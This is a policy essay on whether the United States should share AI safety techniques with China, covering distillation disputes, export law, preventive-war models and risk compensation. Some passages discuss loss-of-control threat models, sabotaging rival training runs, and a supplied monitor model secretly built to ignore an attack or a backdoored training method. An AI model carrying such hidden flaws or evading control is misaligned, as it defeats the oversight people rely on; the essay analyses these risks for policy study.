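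They also treat Chinese incentives differently from those who hope for a grand bargain. Sheehan rejects loosening American chip controls in exchange for more Chinese work on safety. He argues that safety problems change constantly, and that a government working on them only as a concession would do it badly. If looser controls are all Chinese officials want, he would walk away. This protects the export controls but removes the inducement Beijing would probably value most. His approach therefore depends on Chinese leaders being worried about their own systems for their own reasons.

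### Withhold

Trump has opposed a slowdown on the ground that the United States must keep its lead over China, and Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". VOA reports that he does not want to share the American technological lead with China. Put together from the people who make its various parts, the argument for withholding runs:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain great military and economic power, and it would be dangerous for China to have it.
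2. The American lead is only a matter of months, and those months may be decisive.
3. Help with safety can also strengthen a rival's AI, and a more reliable system is more useful to a hostile government.
4. Chinese companies already take what they can from American models, so they would search any safety method for gains in capability too.
5. The two governments get on too badly to agree on conditions for how China may use what it receives.

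Conclusion: the United States should keep its safety methods to itself, at least while China has a chance of catching up.

In a paper describing two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and that America's main task is to avoid squandering its advantage and making it "easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Anthropic is mainly referring to America's advantage in computing power, so the paper supports chip controls more directly than secrecy about safety.

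The claim about months comes partly from RAND, which considers the obvious objection to secrecy, that skilled Chinese researchers will eventually find most of the same methods themselves. RAND sees some truth in this but thinks a short delay could still matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. At that pace, a six-month lead covers more ground than it did in 2025, which strengthens RAND's argument.

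The political part of the argument draws on Chris McGuire's view that the September summit may have produced nearly as much as relations between the two countries allow. He is pessimistic about ambitious cooperation, but VOA also reports that he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build confidence.

The Trump administration proposed an incident channel and offered to compare testing practices, so it does not withhold everything. In practice, the argument for withholding applies to technical methods, and it is stronger for methods that would do more to improve a rival's AI capabilities.

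The American lead also makes a middle course possible. An American laboratory could keep a method secret while it was new and release it about six months later, when Chinese laboratories began to need it for models of similar ability. By then the American laboratory would probably have moved on to newer methods, and the old one would have lost some of its commercial value. Delayed release would not suit a method that also addressed a danger already present in Chinese systems, and someone would have to judge the timing well.

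### The distillation dispute

The accusation that Chinese companies take what they can rests mainly on distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's answers. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, the developer does not need the stronger model's source code or internal parameters. Companies often distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model on a large scale without permission.

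Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, alleging that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which may help explain why such traffic is hard to spot one account at a time. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, said in written testimony to a House committee that all the major American AI companies had made similar complaints.

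The White House made the same accusation in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies alleged that the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The companies supposedly used a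 grey market of intermediaries, known as "transfer stations", to get round American restrictions on who may use the models. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

The next day, a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesperson called the accusation groundless and without legal basis, and said that distillation is a neutral technique and that developers around the world, including American ones, use it. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, also report that the ministry said Washington wants a monopoly over computing power, and that it threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. The spokesperson's defense of distillation leaves room for a narrower disagreement about whether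 doing it on a large scale without the developer's consent is theft.

Some parts of the American case are stronger than others. Anthropic can see the traffic on its own service, so its figures deserve some weight, although it competes commercially with the companies it accuses. The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese development is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, and it is hard to reconcile with the original work that Chinese laboratories publish. The agencies allege only that Beijing was probably aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered them.

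The dispute matters for safety sharing mainly because it weakens trust. A company that used 24,000 false accounts to get around one set of terms might also ignore conditions attached to a safety method. But distillation also weakens the case for secrecy. Kratsios warned that it can strip away the guardrails that keep a model's answers ideologically neutral, and protections against misuse could disappear in the same way. If Chinese laboratories are getting American capabilities anyway, but without the safeguards, keeping safety methods secret would leave China with strong models that are less safe than they could be.

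### What American law permits

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations generally do not cover information that its authors have made freely available. They do restrict the transfer of some unpublished technology, and can treat disclosing it to a Chinese citizen in the United States as an export to China. A laboratory that wants to share a safety method therefore takes the least legal risk by publishing it, which also shares it most widely.

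Private transfers can be much harder. American companies generally need a licence to send any item the regulations cover to a foreign organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Zhipu AI to the list in January 2025, so an American developer that wanted to give Zhipu an unpublished safety tool would probably need a licence first. CNN reports that after the September advisory, Bessent threatened to list Chinese companies that engage in covert, industrial-scale distillation. If he listed all six, American developers would find it difficult to privately help several of the laboratories that most need to be safe.

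Joint research between the two governments has narrowed as well. In December 2024 they renewed their 1979 science and technology agreement for five years but limited it to basic research. The American side emphasised that the new version does not support work on critical and emerging technologies, which include AI.

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would forbid American companies to do AI research in China or with Chinese companies. Congress did not pass it that year, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless both houses approve it first. Such a ban could also stop joint safety projects, since testing a model together is a form of AI research.

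American laboratories face legal obstacles even when they coordinate with each other. Amodei writes that some of the most useful ways for companies in democratic countries to slow down together are legally challenging and will need government support. He was not writing about Chinese companies, but coordination with them would face the same obstacles as well as export rules. A research team can publish a paper on its own, but anything closer to a partnership would need the US government's approval.

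### China's reasons to refuse

Many Chinese officials and commentators suspect that American talk of safety serves to hold China back. This suspicion showed in their reaction to Amodei's essay of 12 September, published four days after the distillation advisory, in which he called for both a slower pace and continued limits on China's access to advanced chips. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes an editorial in the state-run newspaper Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance. The same weekend, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

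Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator on technology policy, made the point more precisely in a Global Times article, which Sputnik carried in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). He finds it contradictory to say that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while seeking a wider American lead. The two aims are logically compatible, since one can want a rival to be both careful and behind. But a Chinese official who hears both from the same person has good reason to ask which aim a given proposal serves.

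Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, believes that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem. Her view gets some support from the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI, which rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to a column in Jewish World Review citing the research group Concordia AI. More papers do not guarantee safer products, but the increase makes it hard to argue that Chinese experts are indifferent to the risk.

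This suspicion creates a problem for RAND's preference for non-technical topics. Risk frameworks and red lines appeal to Washington because they reveal little about American technology, but Beijing may see them as a request to test more and release later, with nothing useful in return. A working tool or training method would be better evidence that the United States wants Chinese systems to be safer, but Americans are most reluctant to share those.

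A Chinese laboratory might also fear hidden flaws in whatever it received. An American testing program could secretly send results back to the United States. A model supplied to monitor other models could ignore a certain kind of attack, or a training method could contain a weakness that only its inventors knew how to exploit. Chinese officials have publicly complained more about containment than about such sabotage, but any competent security service would consider it. Open source code would help, because Chinese engineers could read it and build their own copy. Openness would help less with a trained model, because its parameters are much harder to inspect for a planted fault.

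Beijing may be as reluctant to share information as to accept it. On the Trivium China Podcast, Schaefer suggests that if China had a major AI security incident, the government might not disclose what had happened, judging by its conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic. If she is right, the incident channel could work well for small accidents but fail in a large one.

### Where Amodei's plan fits

Dario Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety and to keep it behind in capability, so both supporters and opponents of sharing can quote him. He sets out three steps in his September essay. First, AI companies would give independent evaluators permanent access much like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments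 "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He does not insist on this exact order.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also supports a firm policy of denial: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In a passage quoted by Sputnik, he says these steps could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

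In November Amodei restated the third step as coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomed the new incident channel. His position is closest to selective sharing, and to Sheehan's in particular. Both want to talk about safety, and neither would relax chip controls to get an agreement. Amodei emphasizes verification more than Sheehan does, and he wants to slow development in the democracies as well. He also supports publishing safety research, so he favors sharing widely the methods his company is willing to release.

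His two aims depend on each other more than his critics recognize. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of a disaster if developers used the time well. A larger lead would let American laboratories slow down without falling behind China. But the measures meant to create that lead also convince Chinese officials that safety is a pretext, and without their cooperation only Western laboratories would slow down.

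### Four questions of fact

The choice between these positions depends partly on values, such as how bad it would be for China to lead in AI. It also depends heavily on four factual questions, and better evidence on any of them could change a reasonable person's mind.

Advocates of wide sharing assume that the United States would fear China less if Chinese AI were safer, because an accident would become less likely. Advocates of withholding reply that a hostile government is more dangerous with a reliable system than with a faulty one. The owner of a safer system might also be tempted to take more risks with it.

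The choice between these positions depends on how much capability a rival gains when it receives a safety technique. If the answer is usually very little, Castro's approach looks attractive and secrecy wastes an opportunity. If it is usually a lot, even Sheehan's test would exclude most technical methods, and RAND would be right to prefer sharing procedures and incident reports.

A safety method may not work in another laboratory, because it might depend on a particular model or on skills that its inventors never wrote down. Sharing a written description would then have smaller benefits and risks than supporters and opponents of sharing expect. To make the method work, the laboratories might need to exchange staff, which American law and Chinese suspicion both make difficult.

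An American who gave a safety method to a Chinese developer would for now mostly have to take the developer's word that it was in use, because neither government has agreed to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories. Sheehan thinks a long conversation often shows whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, but he accepts that this does not guarantee they will act. Amodei wants evaluators inside companies who can check whether the method is being used.

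## Would a rival with safer AI be feared less?

Sharing a safety technique can reduce a government's fear that a rival's AI will escape control but increase its fear that the rival will dominate. Most governments would have both fears, so the effect of sharing depends on how strong each one is and on whether the rival offsets the added safety by taking more risks.

### Why states attack early

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that can roughly foresee how a war would end should both be better off agreeing to that outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that one obstacle to such a deal, even between rational leaders, is that each side has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Another is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep the deal later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon traces preventive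 war to this second obstacle.

In his model, two states divide a disputed good in every period, without end. State A, which is growing stronger, demands a share each time. State B either accepts or fights, and the winner of a war keeps the whole good from then on. A would win a war today with probability p1, and from the next period on with the higher probability p2. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and B will give in, because fighting will have become a worse option for it. A can offer B everything today, but it cannot credibly promise to stay modest tomorrow. B therefore prefers to attack at once if

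δp2 − p1 > C(1 − δ)²

C is B's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much B values the next period compared with this one. If δ is 0.9, holding all of the good forever is worth 10. If A's chance of winning is about to rise from 50 to 60 per cent, B attacks unless war would cost it at least 4, or 40 per cent of that value. If the chance is about to rise only to 56 per cent, a cost of 0.4 is enough to stop B from attacking.

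B attacks because it fears, in Fearon's words, "the peace it will have to accept" once A is stronger, not because it expects A to attack later. Neither side misunderstands the other, and neither is especially greedy. Fearon gives the example of Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was strong enough to break it. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but thinks it made Germany much more willing to risk one.

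Applied to AI, this argument is a problem for advocates of sharing, because safety techniques don't reduce the fear of a shift in power. Even if the Chinese government had complete confidence in American engineers, it could still fear the peace terms it would have to accept after American AI had changed the balance of power. The US government could fear the same from Chinese AI.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the danger of war comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. In one version of Powell's model, war destroys a fraction w of the disputed good, and patient states fight if Δ(1 − w) > w, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the good, an increase of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If war would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough, because a probability cannot rise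 by more than 100 percentage points.

That result is reassuring about nuclear war but much less so about sabotage. The model does not cover an attack that damages one project but leaves both states intact. Still, if a state can stop the shift with less harm to itself, it should be willing to act against a smaller shift.

Powell also argues that, even without a sudden change, a state may decide to fight because deterring its opponent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A government could make the same calculation if it expected to have to defend its power grid and military networks indefinitely against a rival's AI.

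These models describe the conditions that make preventive war possible, but they are poor at predicting it. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in war is partly a matter of chance.

Fearon notes that a rising state can give away or limit some of the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers did something similar in the age of balance-of-power politics, when they let their rivals make compensating gains after one of them had won territory. By this logic, capability spillover can have a benefit. If Beijing fears that it is about to fall far behind, an American safety method that also makes Chinese models more capable gives Beijing less reason to act against American laboratories. The same gain in capability gives Washington more reason to worry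 about Chinese laboratories.

### When one side's safety threatens the other

States can end up in conflict even when all of them are content with what they have. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how many steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

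Jervis uses two games to show when cooperation is possible. In the stag hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Each prefers the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he doubts the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by cheating a partner who cooperates, so mutual trust is not enough.

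An AI race could resemble a stag hunt, in which each government would choose to be careful as long as the other was too, or a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would rather rush ahead of a careful rival. Better information might be enough to solve a stag hunt. RAND's *The Race to AGI* (2025) summarises a study which found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) extends a model of the race to include shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

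Root's result implies that sharing safety techniques could make rivals less restrained. A shared danger makes winning the race less attractive, since a winner who loses control of its AI gains nothing. A technique that removed the danger would also remove this reason for restraint, leaving the two countries in an ordinary contest for power. No current technique comes close to this, but as techniques improve, the two countries can rely less on fear of an accident to restrain them.

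According to Jervis, the security dilemma is mildest when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Some AI safety techniques are easier to recognise as defensive than others. A tool that detects an AI agent leaving its permitted network protects other states as well as its owner, and is of little use for attack. Training that makes a system follow difficult orders reliably is more like the British navy, which could serve attack as well as defence. A state that wants to reassure its rival should therefore prefer to give and receive containment and monitoring techniques.

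Jervis also thinks a state can trust a rival more when it would survive being cheated. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought such a lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe. American officials who think a lead of six or seven months in AI gives them time to correct a mistake will find sharing safety techniques easier than officials who think such a lead will be decisive.

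### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, bases a strategy on the preventive motive. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that bids for sole control of superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

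*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rivals have a reason to act against a state's AI project whether or not the project is safe. If the state loses control of a very powerful system, the system threatens everyone's survival. If the state keeps control, it can use the system to dominate everyone else. A shared safety technique would make the first outcome less likely and, if the project continued, the second more likely. By this argument, a rival would still have a reason for sabotage, but it would be the threat of domination rather than loss of control.

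In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the fear of losing control is greatest for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely. The paper gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state that started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it, because present safeguards are unreliable and nobody can safely rehearse the later stages.

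A state that decided to act could escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the milder measures to suffice. The results of a large training run are hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so engineers might not notice that someone had corrupted it. They also want the threat of sabotage to encourage openness. A state could allow inspections to prove that a data centre serves only ordinary customers, which would give rivals less reason to attack it.

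Critics at RAND doubt that the threat would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A later paper by one of the three, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about the other side's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking.

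The point about hundreds of targets is strong against air strikes on a whole industry, but weaker against covertly corrupting one training run, though the victim of such sabotage can start again. The point about intelligence is harder to answer, because a government that cannot tell how close its rival is to a dangerous system may attack when there is no danger, or wait too long.

The fullest study of the question is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash (2025). They list the variables that make preventive war more or less likely and consider how these apply to the development of AGI. They use three scenarios of how the pressure to attack early could lead to war. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve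 its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

In the second finding, a state that attacks to preserve its monopoly is already ahead and acts because others are catching up. Making the rivals' systems safer would not remove that motive, and any capability they gained from the shared techniques would strengthen it. By this account, the leader is the country most likely to strike first. For now that would be the United States, which also has the most safety techniques to share.

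Others rate the danger higher. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems. Part of the disagreement is about how powerful AI will become. The newsletter Import AI, discussing the RAND study, says the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Leaders who expect AI to change economic growth by a percentage point or two have no reason to start a war over it.

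Data centres have already been attacked on a smaller scale. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, but those strikes were part of an existing war. An attack on the Chinese or American mainland would carry far greater risks.

### When would sharing remove the reason to act?

A simple condition shows how the two fears combine. It is only an illustration: none of the works above contains it, and the numbers are invented. A state acts against its rival's project if

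s(cL + dD) > K

In this condition, c is the chance that the rival loses control of its AI, and L is the harm to the state if that happens. d is the chance that the rival keeps control and gains dominance, and D is the harm to the state from that. s is the chance that sabotage or a strike would work, and K is the loss to the state from trying it, including the danger of retaliation. The condition assumes that a successful action removes both dangers and a failed one removes neither.

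Let L be 100, D be 40, s be 0.5 and K be 10. The table shows what happens as the two probabilities change.

| Situation | c | d | s(cL + dD) | Does the state act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 16 | Yes |
| After sharing, small gain in capability | 0.05 | 0.35 | 9.5 | No |
| After sharing, larger gain in capability | 0.05 | 0.45 | 11.5 | Yes |

Before sharing, the two dangers have a combined expected harm of 20 + 12 = 32, and half of that is more than the harm from acting. A method that cuts the chance of lost control from 20 to 5 per cent removes the reason to act if the chance of dominance rises by only five points, but not if it rises by 15. With these numbers, the state can tolerate a rise of up to 7.5 points, to 37.5 per cent.

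Even in the last row, sharing makes the state safer, reducing the expected harm from the rival's project from 32 to 23. A government could be right to share a method that did not remove its own reason to attack, because the method would still prevent some accidents. Advocates of sharing sometimes need to show only that it reduces expected harm.

The result depends heavily on how bad dominance would be. If a government thinks Chinese dominance would be as harmful as a loss of control, D is 100, and the left side of the condition is 25 before sharing and 20 after sharing with the small gain in capability. That government acts in both cases. With the small gain, a government acts once D is above about 43, only slightly more than the 40 in the example. Much of the dispute between advocates of sharing and advocates of withholding is about the value of D, which no research on AI safety can settle.

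The RAND critics' doubts amount to a low s and a high K. If sabotage would work only one time in five, the left side is 6.4 before any sharing, and the state does not act. If a strike might start a nuclear war, K could be many times 10. In either case the state would not have attacked anyway, so sharing safety techniques prevents no attack. Sharing changes the state's decision only when K is in a middle range, which is 9.5 to 16 in the example with the small gain in capability. K is lower for covert sabotage than for a missile strike, and so more likely to fall in or below that range.

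The state must also believe that the rival uses the method. Suppose a Chinese laboratory gains the capability that comes with an American technique but never applies the safety part. Then c stays at 0.20 while d rises to 0.35, and the left side is 17, worse than before sharing. If q is the state's confidence that the rival uses the method, the state holds back only when

9.5q + 17(1 − q) ≤ 10

which requires q to be at least 0.933. It must be about 93 per cent sure. This is a demanding standard, and inspections or technical checks would have to do most of the work of meeting it. It is also sensitive to the cost of acting: with K at 12 the state needs to be only about 67 per cent sure.

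A state can also lower the left side by reducing the harm it would suffer. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. In the example, defences that cut both L and D by 40 per cent lower the left side from 16 to 9.6, almost the same as successful sharing. They require no agreement with Beijing and no proof that anyone uses a safety method. Defences against a runaway system or a dominant rival may not be that effective, but any comparison should include them.

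### Would the rival take more risks?

So far the condition has treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. But a rival might take more risks if a protective measure made each one safer. This is called risk compensation, and it would push c back up. The worry is old in international politics. Jervis notes that governments commonly believe a secure opponent will be emboldened to act against their interests, and he warns that this belief makes compatible security policies very hard to develop.

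RAND compares sharing AI safety techniques to providing "seatbelts and brakes", which could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. A developer or general who trusts a system more will use it for more important tasks. RAND is concerned that China might put AI that is slightly safer but still unreliable into military systems, where a malfunction could start a crisis. American officials once had a similar worry about giving Pakistan better locks for its nuclear weapons, because greater control might have led Pakistan to keep them at higher readiness.

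RAND generally prefers sharing procedures to sharing technical methods, but it concedes that some procedures could also make a rival more willing to deploy AI. A convincing risk-management framework, for example, might persuade a cautious ministry to approve a system it would otherwise have rejected. Withholding technical methods therefore does not avoid the problem.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says that, without coordination, whether a state starts an intelligence recursion depends on how likely it thinks a loss of control is. Suppose a government would accept a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It estimates the risk at 20 per cent, so it does not start. A foreign safety method then lowers the estimate to 8 per cent, and the government goes ahead. The method has more than halved the risk of each attempt, but the world now faces an 8 per cent chance of disaster from a project that previously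 posed none.

Whether better safety methods raise or lower total risk depends on what was limiting the developer's speed. In a second invented example, a developer chooses a speed x, and its chance of disaster is x/k, where k measures the quality of its safety methods. If it avoids disaster, it keeps what it already has, worth a, and gains x, up to a maximum gain of 0.5. If disaster strikes, it is left with nothing. The developer therefore chooses the speed that maximizes (a + x)(1 − x/k). That speed is (k − a)/2, but never less than 0 or more than 0.5.

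The table compares a developer with much to lose by gambling (a = 1) and one that expects to lose everything if it falls behind (a = 0).

| Quality of safety methods (k) | Risk of disaster, developer with much to lose | Risk of disaster, desperate developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% |

The developer with much to lose starts slowly, at a speed of 0.125. When its methods improve, it chooses to go four times as fast, and its risk rises from 10 to 25 per cent. The risk doesn't return to 10 per cent until its methods are four times as good as at the start. The desperate developer is already going as fast as is useful, so every improvement makes it safer.

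Better safety knowledge therefore raises total risk when danger was the main reason for caution, going faster still brings benefits, and the improvement is moderate. The developer gains in every case because it receives the benefits of speed, but foreigners who would share the disaster and not the benefits can end up worse off. A moderate improvement is also the kind a laboratory is most likely to have available to share.

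The example has only one developer, whereas in a real race a laboratory that speeds up may frighten its competitors into doing the same. It also assumes that developers know their own risks, and overconfidence would make the compensation worse. If a new method made a laboratory twice as safe but the laboratory believed it was ten times safer, it would choose its speed based on the wrong figure.

Advocates of sharing can reasonably point to how intense the race already is. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that officials who think losing to a rival is intolerable might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. If leaders are already desperate enough to accept such high risks, danger does little to restrain them,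 and a better safety method mostly makes them safer. The argument for sharing is then strongest when the race is most dangerous. Sharing in a calmer period would be politically easier, but it could remove a restraint that was still working.

The effect also depends on the type of technique. A method that makes a system more reliable encourages its owner to rely on it more. A test that uncovers hidden deception can have the opposite effect, because it may show a developer that its system is more dangerous than the developer thought. In the example, such a test leaves k unchanged and corrects an estimate that was too high, so the developer slows down. Evaluations that reveal dangers are therefore less likely to cause risk compensation than training methods that improve reliability.

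Even partial risk compensation can matter. In the earlier condition, with c at 0.05 and d at 0.35, the state resumes its attack plans once c is above 0.06. If the rival responded to the safer method by running a quarter more dangerous projects, c would rise to about 0.062. The state would then resume its plans, even though the rival would still be less than a third as likely to lose control as before. The example deliberately uses numbers close to the limit, but it shows that a rival can become much safer and still not be safe enough for the state to hold back.

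### Does it help to know more about the rival?

Exchanges about safety also give each side information about the other. Sheehan hopes each side will become confident that the other understands the technology and its risks, but he does not ask either to trust the other's intentions. An American official who has heard Chinese engineers explain in detail how they test for deception will probably lower his estimate of c. He may also conclude that they are better engineers than he had thought, and raise his estimate of d.

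Powell uses a historical case to warn against assuming that uncertainty causes wars and knowledge prevents them. In the 1930s, Britain made a series of concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted, then went to war after learning that it could not satisfy him. Some rivals are at peace partly because they do not yet know how far apart they are. If American and Chinese officials shared information and found that their most advanced unreleased systems were nearly equal, each might decide that slowing down was too dangerous.

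According to Import AI's discussion of the RAND study, officials need to understand how powerful AI could become to govern it, but those who understand this are also more likely to consider an attack. A scientist who briefs ministers on loss of control to win support for safety work cannot control whether they respond by supporting that work or by considering an attack.

Statements alone will do little to reassure either side. Fearon shows that a rival learns nothing from a statement that any government would make whatever its real intentions, and every government says it takes safety seriously. A signal is informative if sending it means giving up something that a less sincere government would keep. Handing over a useful safety method could be such a signal. A government determined to dominate would be reluctant to give its rival anything that also improved the rival's AI, so the gift is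 more convincing if it improves capabilities somewhat. Beijing would learn something about Washington's present aims from the gift, but as Jervis points out, leaders cannot bind their successors.

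## How much capability passes along with safety research?

There is no good measurement of how much a shared safety technique strengthens a rival's AI. RAND describes three ways it could do so: the technique can raise safety and capability at once, a developer can put it to a different use, or it can teach researchers something that later leads to better systems. They differ in how soon the rival's AI improves and in whether the side that shares could have predicted the improvement.

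### Training that makes a model safer and more useful

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example of a technique that improves both safety and capability. Raters mark down dangerous answers, but they also mark down wrong or incomplete ones, so the same training makes a model safer and more useful. The method also works for whatever values the raters hold. RAND points out that a developer could use it to teach a model respect for freedom and equality, or Chinese Communist Party ideology.

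Safety work can also make a system fit for a job without making it more capable, as Bucknall and colleagues note. Suppose a bank won't let an AI agent move money because it makes a serious mistake once in 500 transactions. If a monitoring method catches nine in ten of these mistakes, the bank may start using the agent, even though tests of the model's ability would show no improvement. An army could reason the same way.

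Chinese developers have trained models on human feedback for years, so the example shows how capability can pass along with safety research but is little help in predicting the effect of sharing a new technique. A more current example is *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), in which Huawei researchers tested how well 32 open models resist attempts to draw out harmful answers. They attribute the three safest models' results to built-in reasoning and self-reflection. If they are right, a laboratory sharing what made such a model safe would have to explain how it trained the model to reason, which is among its most valuable knowledge.

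### Tests that become training targets

The tests of hacking skill that RAND warned about can be repurposed for training. Such a test consists of tasks and a program that checks whether the model succeeded, for instance by looking for a file that only an intruder could have read. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things. A developer can let a model attempt each task thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass, which trains the skill the test was meant to detect.

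The example is hypothetical, and there seems to be no public case of a developer training a model on a rival's safety test. The gain would depend on what the developer already had. ExploitBench, the benchmark for turning software flaws into attacks, is public, and any laboratory able to train on it could probably write similar tasks itself. It would therefore add less than a private test of a rare skill.

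An evaluation can also reveal how to get better results from a model. Testers try many ways of prompting a model to find the most it can do, and the methods that work help anyone else who uses it. Bucknall and colleagues cite the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. Some developers now include it in the standing instructions of their reasoning models. A rival that learned such a method could use it immediately.

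Two governments could limit the problem by comparing test results without sharing the tests. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep test data private during an evaluation.

### Findings that inspire new designs

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its answers. According to RAND, their discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, though it gives no examples. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, an online post, describes one case, which began with work at Anthropic on induction heads. These are parts of a model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that followed it will come next. If "Osirak reactor" has appeared in a text, an induction head predicts "reactor" the next time "Osirak" appears.

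Most language models are transformers, which compare each word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of the text, but they used to be clearly worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, a paper from December 2022, used small recall puzzles based on the induction-head research to find out why. The models had trouble recalling particular earlier words and comparing words across a text. The paper introduced a new layer, H3, that does both, and this brought state space models close to transformers in predicting text.

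Mamba, a well-known model design from late 2023, builds on H3. In 2025, Tencent released Hunyuan-TurboS, a large model that combines Mamba layers with transformer layers. American research that began partly as safety work therefore helped a Chinese company under chip controls run a large model more cheaply.

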